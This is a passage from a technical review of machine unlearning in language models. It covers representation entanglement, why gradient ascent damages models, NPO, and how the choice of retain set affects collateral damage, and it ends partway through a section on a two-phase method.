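The Variance Entanglement Score (VES), which Zhao and colleagues applied to unlearning in 2024, compares the spread within each group of examples with the distance between the groups. Run some forget examples $F$ and retain examples $R$ through the model and record one activation vector $\phi$ for each. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ be the two group averages and $\mu$ the average of all the vectors. Then

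$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\|\phi_i-\mu_F\|^2 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R}\|\phi_j-\mu_R\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

A high score means the groups overlap. For example, if the activations are single numbers, with forget examples at 1 and 3 and retain examples at 5 and 7, the score is $2/4 = 0.5$. Moving the retain examples to 3 and 5 halves the distance between the averages and raises the score to 2.

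Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, computed VES from a model's final-layer activations, averaged over each text and scaled to length 1. With this scaling, the spread is $1 - \|\mu_F\|^2$ for the forget group and $1 - \|\mu_R\|^2$ for the retain group, so VES depends only on the group averages. A few retain examples deep inside the forget group would barely change it. Wybitul and colleagues therefore added two measures that compare the full distributions, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance.

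All three measure how much representations overlap. The damage an update does to retained capabilities depends on parameters, through the retain curvature, and the same weights can produce distinct final activations for two subjects. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a low VES means less damage.

### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning algorithm, so other differences could have explained their results. Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and kept the data and algorithm fixed. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on the 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article labelled as biology, about 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent set, and all other articles formed the retain set.

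To control entanglement they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method that Shilov and colleagues designed in 2025 to confine a subject to chosen parameters. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons as a biology subnetwork. SGTM then treats each training example in one of three ways:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that the example updates |
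|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Whole network | Biology subnetwork only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Biology subnetwork set to zero | Everything except the biology subnetwork |
| The other 90% | Whole network | All weights |

Blocking the gradient from biology text keeps the rest of the network from learning biology directly. Setting the subnetwork to zero trains the rest of the network to handle other subjects without it. Shilov and colleagues used SGTM so they could delete the subnetwork later, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place and tried ordinary unlearning methods.

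The six models had standard training first, then used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training steps. Scattering the SGTM steps at random would have given less control, because even a few can draw much of a subject into its subnetwork. Biology became more separate from the retain set by all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the biggest change between 40 and 60 per cent. It also separated from the adjacent subjects, by about two-thirds as much. The retain and adjacent sets, which SGTM did not try to separate, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology.

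They applied three unlearning methods to each model, none of which used information about how the model was trained. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is gradient difference with more weight on forget tokens that the model predicts confidently. RMU scrambles activations on forget text and holds them steady on retain text. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values, and its loss contains no forget data. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds.

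The comparison is at the point where the loss on biology text has risen by 0.4, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token has fallen by about a third.

| Method | Retain cost: standard model compared with the most disentangled | Cost on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| RMU | About 4 times higher | No clear order |
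| WDR | About 1.3 times higher, with overlapping error ranges | Higher, with overlapping error ranges |

WGA gives the clearest result. Its models fall into two groups, those with up to 40 per cent SGTM and those with 60 per cent or more, and separation also jumps between 40 and 60 per cent. RMU's ratio applies to very small amounts of damage, about a hundredth of WDR's, and the model with 20 per cent SGTM did as well as the most disentangled ones. The effect is weak for WDR, plausibly because it pushes on all the weights regardless of what they store, so the location of biology knowledge should matter less.

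Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM changes the training procedure and may alter other properties of the model. For example, SGTM gathers biology into a small part of the network, which may make a forget gradient easier to confine there even if overlap in the representations has no effect of its own. SGTM also trains the model to handle other subjects without that part, which should directly lower the retain curvature of the weights in that part. The models also had different losses before unlearning. If confinement left a model with less knowledge of biology, a rise of 0.4 could represent a larger share of that knowledge. The five seeds repeat only the unlearning, so the error ranges leave out variation between training runs.

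Still, the data and unlearning algorithms were the same throughout, so something about the trained models caused the fourfold difference under WGA. At least some of the usual damage is therefore avoidable, and the dual-use argument cannot explain that part.

The result on adjacent subjects is most relevant to a developer with missing data, because no method trained on the adjacent articles. Under WGA, disentanglement protected these subjects about as well as it protected the retain set. But the measure is the average loss over whole articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and most of the words in them can be predicted without knowing biology. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model still knew how a vaccine works, which is the kind of knowledge it should lose if the dual-use argument is right. All three methods also used retained data, so the experiment does not show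 how much disentanglement would help without any.

### Well-connected facts

Entanglement within the forget set may affect how completely a method forgets. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with facts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They built a graph for each subject by linking people, places and other things that occur together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. A prompt $x$ then gets the score

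$$\sum_{n \in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)},$$

where $N_x$ is the set of things named in the prompt, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ counts how often the prompt names each one, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is its distance in the graph from the nearest of a few central figures. Naming a central figure once adds 1 to the score, and naming something two links away adds 0.72.

Each subject was unlearned from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using two methods. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations to prompts from the forget set. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained text. A panel of language models, calibrated on human labels, judged the answers to 1,200 prompts per subject.

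Before unlearning, models were more likely to recall the fact when the prompt had a higher score, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP the correlations were still positive but weaker, from 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL they were negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, from −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues propose that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly. They also propose that WHP changes the answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

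They then rewrote prompts to change the score without changing the question, mostly by adding or removing names, and measured the share of answers that were correct:

| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

These changes show that wording affects recall, and that the direction of the effect depends on the method. They are weaker evidence about shared parameters, because the score describes the prompt and the experiment didn't examine the weights. A prompt with more names gives the model more clues, which could explain the rise under WHP. It also looks more like the forget set, so a model that has learned to fail on such names would do worse under GA+KL. Before the rewriting, though, high-scoring prompts did better than low-scoring ones under GA+KL (0.37 against 0.13),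 which is inconsistent with the negative correlation.

Shah and colleagues measured what leaks from the forget set, whereas Wybitul and colleagues measured damage to everything else. The two results are compatible. If shared parameters explain the reversal, gradient ascent makes the model forget well-connected facts most thoroughly because it damages the parameters they share, and retained facts connected to the same things would be at risk too.

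### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, disputes the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together, known as superposition. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata says the exact figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

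The essay also reports experiments on InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the original evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were interpretable. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

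This would make superposition a smaller cause of damage, but broad neurons could also cause it. A neuron that represents a single concept, such as viruses in general, is still needed for both hazardous and harmless virology. If Cammarata is right, unlearning should mostly damage related knowledge and spare distant subjects, and closely related subjects should be harder to separate in smaller models.

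Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view of neurons by looking at what each one adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. This does not make capabilities separable, as one of the paper's examples shows. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This single, easily described function is useful for two unrelated facts, so switching the neuron off to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

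Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact seems to depend on a combination of functions, most of which the model also uses for related facts.

Language models use many neurons at each step. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step in a 35-billion-parameter model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some were polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from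 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept per token grew about twentyfold.

For entanglement, the share of a model's neurons that a token needs matters more than the number. If the neurons for two unrelated tokens were chosen independently, 38 per cent of those needed for one would also serve the other in the smallest Gemma model, and 21.5 per cent in the largest. Real neurons are not chosen independently, and related tokens surely have more in common. But the trend suggests that unrelated subjects overlap less by chance in larger models, which would help unlearning.

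### Does locating knowledge help to remove it?

If a developer knew which weights stored the forget set, a method could change only those weights. This would limit the damage to other capabilities that depend on those weights, even without retained data. Several methods try to find such weights and then change only them.

The evidence is mixed on whether one can remove knowledge by identifying and changing particular parameters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and concluded that it does not hold. However, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified "concept vectors" in the weights of two open models, each representing one concept, and found that deleting a vector removed the knowledge. Its benchmark includes only concepts for which such vectors were found, so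 it provides little evidence about knowledge that is more spread out.

Differences in how researchers look for the weights may explain some of the disagreement. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared methods that trace which components most affect the answer with one that looks for where the model retrieves the fact. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer to see where the athlete's sport first became readable. They hypothesised that the retrieval stage is the better target. If unlearning only blocks a later stage, the fact remains in the activations, and an attacker may find another way to extract it.

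All these experiments are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing locating methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the locations in advance. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing dataset of synthetic personal details, split the people into six groups, and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, whereas ordinary text updated all of the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set.

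Existing unlearning methods did well on tests of the models' outputs, but their updates were highly imprecise, and attacks could recover the forgotten details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. Locating knowledge can therefore help a great deal, and the negative result of Lee and colleagues may reflect how poorly current methods locate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the methods they tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

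LACUNA is a favourable case, however, because its forget and retain groups occupy separate weights by design. The details of one group are therefore not entangled with those of another, as facts in an ordinary model can be. Phone numbers and driving licences also have few logical links to anything else. A perfect map of the weights used for hazardous virology might show that harmless virology uses most of the same ones.

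## Why gradient ascent damages the model, with or without retain data

Entanglement makes any unlearning method harm other capabilities, but gradient ascent has another problem that would exist even in a perfectly disentangled model. Training gives every example a weight of 1 in the total loss, and retraining without the forget set lowers the weight of each forget example to 0. Gradient ascent makes that weight negative, so it trains the model to be wrong about the forget set, which is different from never having learned it.

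Let $S_R$ and $S_F$ be the total losses on the retain set and the forget set. The original training minimises $S_R + S_F$, retraining without the forget set minimises $S_R$, and gradient difference minimises $S_R - \rho S_F$ for some positive $\rho$. Retained data makes it possible to include $S_R$, but gradient difference still gives $S_F$ a negative weight, whereas retraining gives it a weight of zero.

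### No ceiling and no stopping point

A language model's loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to that token. Ordinary training slows down by itself because the gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent instead increases the loss, which has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier the gradient on an already forgotten example keeps a roughly constant size, so each further step moves the outputs about as far as the one before. A language model trained this way ends up writing gibberish, an outcome they call catastrophic collapse.

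A developer therefore has to decide when to stop. To match a retrained model, they would need to stop when the forget loss reaches the retrained model's, but nobody knows that value without retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, add that the model unlearns examples at different speeds, so each example might need its own stopping point.

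The retrained model may also do well on the forget set. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of $m$ training examples. The retrained model has never seen them, so for that model they are like fresh test examples, and its chance of getting each one right is its test accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

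With 1,000 forget examples and a test accuracy of 90 per cent, there is at most a 1.4 per cent chance that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set differs from 90 per cent by 5 points or more. A method that drives forget accuracy to zero ends up about 90 points below the retrained model. With only 100 examples, the bound on this probability is above 1, so it gives no information.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that worsening a model on a random forget set inevitably harms its test performance. The lemma doesn't prove this, because a large network could memorise wrong answers to those examples and keep its test accuracy. It does prove that such a network would differ from a retrained one.

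### Descent on retained data can still lead the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse a form of logistic regression in which each weight $w$ can be solved for separately. Suppose a pattern appears in a share $a$ of the retained examples and a share $b$ of the forget examples, and always points to the correct label. With an exponential loss and a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the weight on that pattern settles where $\lambda w = c\,e^{-w}$. A larger $c$ gives a larger weight, and $c$ depends on the objective:

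| Objective | $c$ | $w$ if $a = 0.222$, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | the pattern's share of all the data | 2.24 |
| Retraining | $a$ | 2.28 |
| Average retain loss minus average forget loss | $a - b$ | 1.87 |

The last column assumes that the forget set is 10 per cent of the data and $\lambda = 0.01$. The pattern is less common in the forget set than elsewhere, so retraining raises its weight slightly. Descent-ascent lowers it, and stopping early doesn't help because every step moves the model further from the retrained one. With a forget set of this size, this happens whenever $b$ is between about 9 and 100 per cent of $a$.

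If the pattern is equally common in both sets, as it would be on average in a random forget set, retraining leaves its weight unchanged, but descent-ascent reduces it to zero because the two sets' gradients cancel exactly and only the penalty acts on it. If the pattern is more common in the forget set, ascent at least starts in the right direction, and a well-chosen stopping point could help.

The weighting contributes to this failure. When the forget set is 10 per cent of the data, subtracting the average forget loss from the average retain loss gives each forget example nine times the weight of a retained example ($\rho = 9$). A smaller $\rho$ would do less harm, but any positive value still overshoots retraining.

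Later training on retained data does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with two weights and four clusters of points on a line:

| Position | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | − | + | − | + |
| Number of points | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The model cannot fit all four clusters, so it gets the single point at 3 wrong. It would do the same if retrained without two of the points at 4. Under descent-ascent, the gradients of those two forget points cancel the gradients of the two retained points beside them. The cluster then has no effect on the objective, and the best solution gets both retained points at 4 wrong. This solution is a local minimum of the retained loss, so more training on retained data does not correct the errors. A lower weight on ascent would fix this case, but a similar example exists for any fixed weight.

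The same paper tests ascent on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each setting, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they measured the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of classification margins, then took the 95th percentile over images. Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it, whether or not they included descent on retained images. For a forget set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For another set, containing 0.2 per cent of the data, some runs with retained data succeeded, but they still needed about a quarter of the compute of retraining.

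Plain ascent seemed to work in some runs with only ten random images to forget, but identifying those runs required comparing them with retrained models, which a developer would not have. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also recommend checking how much retraining changes the model's outputs on the forget set. On MNIST's handwritten digits, retraining changes the outputs so little that a method can appear to succeed by doing almost nothing.

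### How the forget set affects other outputs

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate how far gradient difference ends up from the retrained model when it has all the retained data and reaches its minimum. Their result is exact for linear regression. Take one forget example with input $x$, and let $e$ be the retrained model's error on it. Let $H$ be the retain curvature plus a small regularisation term, let $n$ be the number of training examples, and define

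$$k = \tfrac{1}{n}\,x^\top H^{-1}x, \qquad k_a = \tfrac{1}{n}\,a^\top H^{-1}x$$

for any other input $a$. At the minimum, the pull of the retained data balances the push from the forget example, so the model's error $u$ on that example satisfies $u = e + \rho k u$. Solving for $u$ gives $e/(1-\rho k)$. The output on $a$ then differs from the retrained model's by

$$\frac{\rho\,k_a}{1-\rho k}\,e.$$

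Zhao and colleagues call $k$ the forget self-leverage. It is high when the forget example is unlike anything in the retain set, and it amplifies the error. With $k = 0.1$, setting $\rho = 1$ multiplies the error by 1.1, $\rho = 9$ multiplies it by 10, and at $\rho = 10$ the minimum no longer exists. When $a$ is a retained input, $k_a$ is the retain cross-leverage, which determines how much of the change reaches the retained output. The formula already assumes that the whole retain set is used, so more retained data cannot remove the error.

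In a test on MNIST, four methods unlearned a whole digit and reached nearly the same forget loss, with zero accuracy on that digit. But the difference between their outputs on the forget set and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.509 for a projection method. SimNPO did well because its weights on the forget examples fell to about 0.0001, which nearly eliminated the gradient ascent and left ordinary training on retained data.

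For neural networks, the formula is only a local approximation. Its predictions correlated well with the actual gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (0.89 to 0.98 on forget examples and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained ones), but Zhao and colleagues measured these gaps in models they had moved only slightly away from the retrained model. Unlearning has to start from the original model and can reach a different solution, for which the predictions fail. On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, leverage scores computed before unlearning partly predicted which retained examples would change most (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49). Simpler scores, such as each example's loss, did about as well.

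### When ascent and descent cancel

Ascent can also fail by leaving the model where it was. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study whether descent-ascent can move a model away from a minimum where the gradient is zero for every training example. This depends on coherence, which is high when the losses on different examples curve in the same directions.

Suppose a model has one weight, and the losses on the retained and forget sets both have curvature 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the update multiplies the descent term by 0.7 and the ascent term by 0.3. Each step then multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.96$, so the model moves back towards the minimum. If the two losses instead depend on separate weights, the distance along the forget weight grows by 3 per cent a step while the retained weight stays near its minimum. Chang and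 Khanna's theorems also account for the noise from training on small batches, and show that a model with higher coherence can withstand more of this noise before it leaves the minimum.

In the logistic regression example, the same cancellation reduced a useful weight to zero because that example also penalizes large weights. Chang and Khanna's model has no such penalty, so it stops changing when the data gradients cancel.

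Chang and Khanna also predict that memorised examples are easier to forget, since fitting the noise in one example uses directions that few others share. They tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images before training. After 450 unlearning steps, the forget loss was 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, although results varied widely between runs. They count any escape from the original minimum as success, so their theory doesn't show that the new model is useful or resembles a retrained one.

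### Why the weights and forget set may not be enough

Without retained data, a developer may not be able to work out what model retraining would produce. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $wx$, and least-squares training on two examples gave $w = 2$. The example to forget is $x = 1$, $y = 3$.

| The other example | Retrained weight |
|---|---|
| $x = 1$, $y = 1$ | 1 |
| $x = 3$, $y = 17/3$ | 17/9 ≈ 1.89 |

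The original weight and the forget gradients are the same in both cases. A method that uses only these must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong in at least one. To distinguish the cases, the method would also need the retain curvature, which is 1 in the first row and 9 in the second.

Training in stages adds another unknown, the order of the stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two linear models with more weights than training examples. Both learn from datasets A and B, but in opposite orders. Each stage fits one dataset while penalising movement away from the previous stage's weights, so the models end up different. Gradient ascent on the same forget set then changes the difference between their weights, $\Delta$, according to

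$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{m}X_F^\top X_F,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the rows of $X_F$ are the $m$ forget inputs. The difference grows exponentially in every direction that the forget inputs span. At 1 per cent a step, 500 steps multiply it by about 145. Eventually the two models cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

Retraining in opposite orders would also give two different models, so each unlearned model should arguably have its own target. Separate targets matter for short runs, but in a long run the difference between the unlearned models grows larger than the fixed difference between the targets, so at least one unlearned model must miss its target.

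Yu and colleagues tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages, on instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The experiments included no retrained models for comparison, so they show that training order affects unlearning but not which order brings the unlearned model closest to a retrained one.

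The result covers only methods that rely entirely on forget-set gradients. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data or prepare the model during training. After staged training, the model may not be at a minimum of the loss on all its training data, so the shortcut that derives the retain gradient from the forget gradient may be unreliable.

### Which limits apply to output suppression

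A developer who only wants to suppress outputs is aiming for a low score on the forget set, even when that set is chosen at random, and does not need to match a retrained model. The impossibility result therefore does not apply. The developer can also decide more easily when to stop, using the forget set alone to check whether the unwanted outputs have become unlikely enough.

Damage to retained outputs matters under both goals. Under either one, reducing a shared weight to zero ruins the predictions that depend on it, cross-leverage spreads changes from forget examples to retained ones, and high coherence can prevent the model from forgetting at all.

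The order in which a model learned its responses can also affect what gradient ascent suppresses. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings for agreeing to harmful requests and one for refusing them, in six orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the agreeing phrasings. In four of the orders only that phrasing became unlikely, and in the other two both agreeing phrasings did. A developer who tested only the phrasing in the forget set would not notice the difference.

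### How NPO slows the collapse

The shrinking weights in NPO's gradient slow the collapse. Suppose an answer is already unlikely, and each step of plain ascent lowers its log-probability by 1. NPO multiplies that step by

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta s}},$$

where $s$ is the amount by which the log-probability has already fallen. With $\beta = 0.1$, the totals are roughly:

| Steps | Fall under plain ascent | Fall under NPO |
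|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with forget examples that have little in common, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. This gives a developer much more time to stop training. On TOFU, the match with the retrained model levelled off after several epochs under NPO, but peaked briefly and then collapsed under ascent.

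NPO still lowers the probability of the forget-set answers towards zero, even where a retrained model would assign them a sizeable probability. A retain loss can partly correct this. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved general usefulness and brought the answers about forgotten authors closer to the retrained model's. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would. At a weight of 5, the answers matched the retrained model's less closely, possibly because the NPO term had too little influence.

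## Which knowledge is damaged, and why methods ask for data close to the forget set

A KL penalty corrects the model most strongly where its outputs on retained data have changed most, so a retained example whose output has hardly changed contributes almost nothing. If unlearning harms 1 per cent of the retained examples, a random batch of 32 will contain no harmed examples 72 per cent of the time. A developer who could predict which examples would be harmed could include some of them in every batch.

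Nobody knows before the update which knowledge unlearning will damage, so researchers usually assume that the most damage is to examples that resemble the forget set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) lists three kinds of these "neighbour sets" in the literature: people directly connected to the person being forgotten, people with a looser link such as the same profession, and questions with a similar sentence structure. *Opt-Out* (2024) compares neighbours to hard negatives, which are easily confused examples that help a model learn to tell two things apart. It argues that general text may not separate a person's facts from related ones. Its retain set for each person covers ten other people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from that person's page, chosen partly by page views.

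### Damage by subject

TOFU gave the assumption early support. In 2024, Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5 per cent of its fictional authors from Llama-2-7B. Scores on the remaining fictional authors fell sharply, even though these authors were the retain set. Scores on real authors fell less, and scores on world facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues suggested that data close in meaning to the forget set would make a good retain set.

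However, the remaining authors resembled the forget set in more than subject matter. The model had learned both groups in the same fine-tuning stage, from questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same instructions. Any of these similarities could explain the order.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured the pattern on knowledge that models had probably learned in pretraining. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages, each from a single subject. They then unlearned each set separately from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, a self-distillation method. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on other subjects. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B,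 they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Accuracy fell almost as much on other subjects as on the same subject, so a retain set that covered only the same subject would have missed much of the damage. Some of this wider damage may come from the passages' shared style, since all of them were encyclopaedia articles. Knowledge of subjects near biology was also damaged in the Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues, where no retain loss protected it.

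### Damage by sentence form

Two questions can have the same form and unrelated subjects. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested whether form matters by removing ten famous people from Llama-3-8B and 1 per cent of TOFU's authors from Llama-2-7B. If the forget set asks when J. K. Rowling was born, their three kinds of neighbouring question look like this:

| Kind of neighbour | Example |
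|---|---|
| Same profession | A question about Mark Twain's work on a river |
| Closely linked person | A question about Emma Watson's first lead role |
| Same sentence form | "When was Nelson Mandela born?" |

To measure how similar two questions are in form, they replaced names with placeholders and counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity is $1 - d/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of the longer question. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" have a similarity of 0.88. They grouped similar questions in the forget set, put new names into the shared templates, and kept only the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

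Chang and Lee compared gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that train the model to give answers such as "I don't know". They tuned all four to forget by similar amounts. On both the real people and TOFU, performance consistently fell more on questions with the same form as those in the forget set than on the other kinds. They tested questions about people in the same profession and about closely linked people only for the real people, and performance fell about equally on the two. It fell most on questions that matched the forget set in both form and subject.

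Another comparison is evidence against subject as the main cause. The forget set contained only real people, yet same-form questions about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters mostly lost more than those about people.

Sentence form may not be the whole explanation either. A question about Mandela's birth date has the same wording as the one about Rowling's, but it also asks for the same kind of fact. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, the same-form group still lost more. Unlearning may therefore have weakened something the model uses to recall birth dates in general. Chang and Lee also tested only short questions built on a few templates, not hazardous or copyrighted text. Virology papers repeat sentence forms less, so form may matter less when they are the forget set.

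*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measured the overlap more directly, by comparing activations and gradients in models unlearned by three different methods. On both measures, data with the same form as the forgotten data was much more similar to it than data on the same topic was. An update along the forget gradient should do more harm to examples with similar gradients, which fits Chang and Lee's result. But the paper measured these gradients after unlearning, and they may have been less similar in the original model.

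### What a closer retain set gains

Chang and Lee also used each kind of neighbour as the retain set and tested the resulting models on all three kinds. Training on same-form questions best protected other same-form questions, by an average of 14.7 percentage points with ordinary descent and 7.35 with a KL penalty. In many cases, it also protected the other two kinds about as well as their own retain sets did, or better. A developer who can choose only one kind of neighbour for this task should therefore probably choose same-form questions.

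Retaining data close to the forget set can protect neighbouring knowledge only slightly better than retaining general text. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced a retain set of close neighbours with general Wikipedia text. The average score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with gradient descent on the retain set, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL penalty.

A close retain set can also work against forgetting. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that later training on harmless data can bring back forgotten content, and that data with the same form does this more reliably than data on the same topic. It proposes rewriting the forget questions in varied forms, so that unlearning does not mainly suppress a template.

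In *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues treat the choice of data as a search problem that starts from an unwanted answer. They report that randomised retrieval gives a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than deterministic retrieval.

### Restoring adjacent examples in a second phase

If lowering the loss on adjacent examples also makes the model remember the forget set, a developer can first make the model forget, then restore its performance on the adjacent examples under a constraint. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting the retain set into an adjacent part and a remote part.

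Their first phase raises the forget loss $L_f$ while holding the loss on the remote part at its original value. With $c$ as the rise in the remote loss, each step reduces

$$-L_f + \lambda c + \frac{\mu}{2}c^2,$$

and then adds $\mu c$ to $\lambda$. The weight on the remote part therefore keeps growing for as long as its loss is too high, which saves the developer from tuning a fixed weight. This phase leaves out the adjacent examples, and the model usually gets worse on them.

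The second phase trains on the adjacent examples, projecting their gradient away from the gradients of the forget loss and the remote loss to hold both losses steady. But this protects only the average forget loss. If two forget examples each have a loss of 5, training could change these losses to 0 and 10. The average would still be 5, but the model would have relearned the first example.

Cheng and colleagues prevent this with the Wasserstein-2 distance. They sort the $N$ forget losses from before the second phase as $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$ and the current ones as $b_1 \le \dots \le b_N$, and compute

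$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

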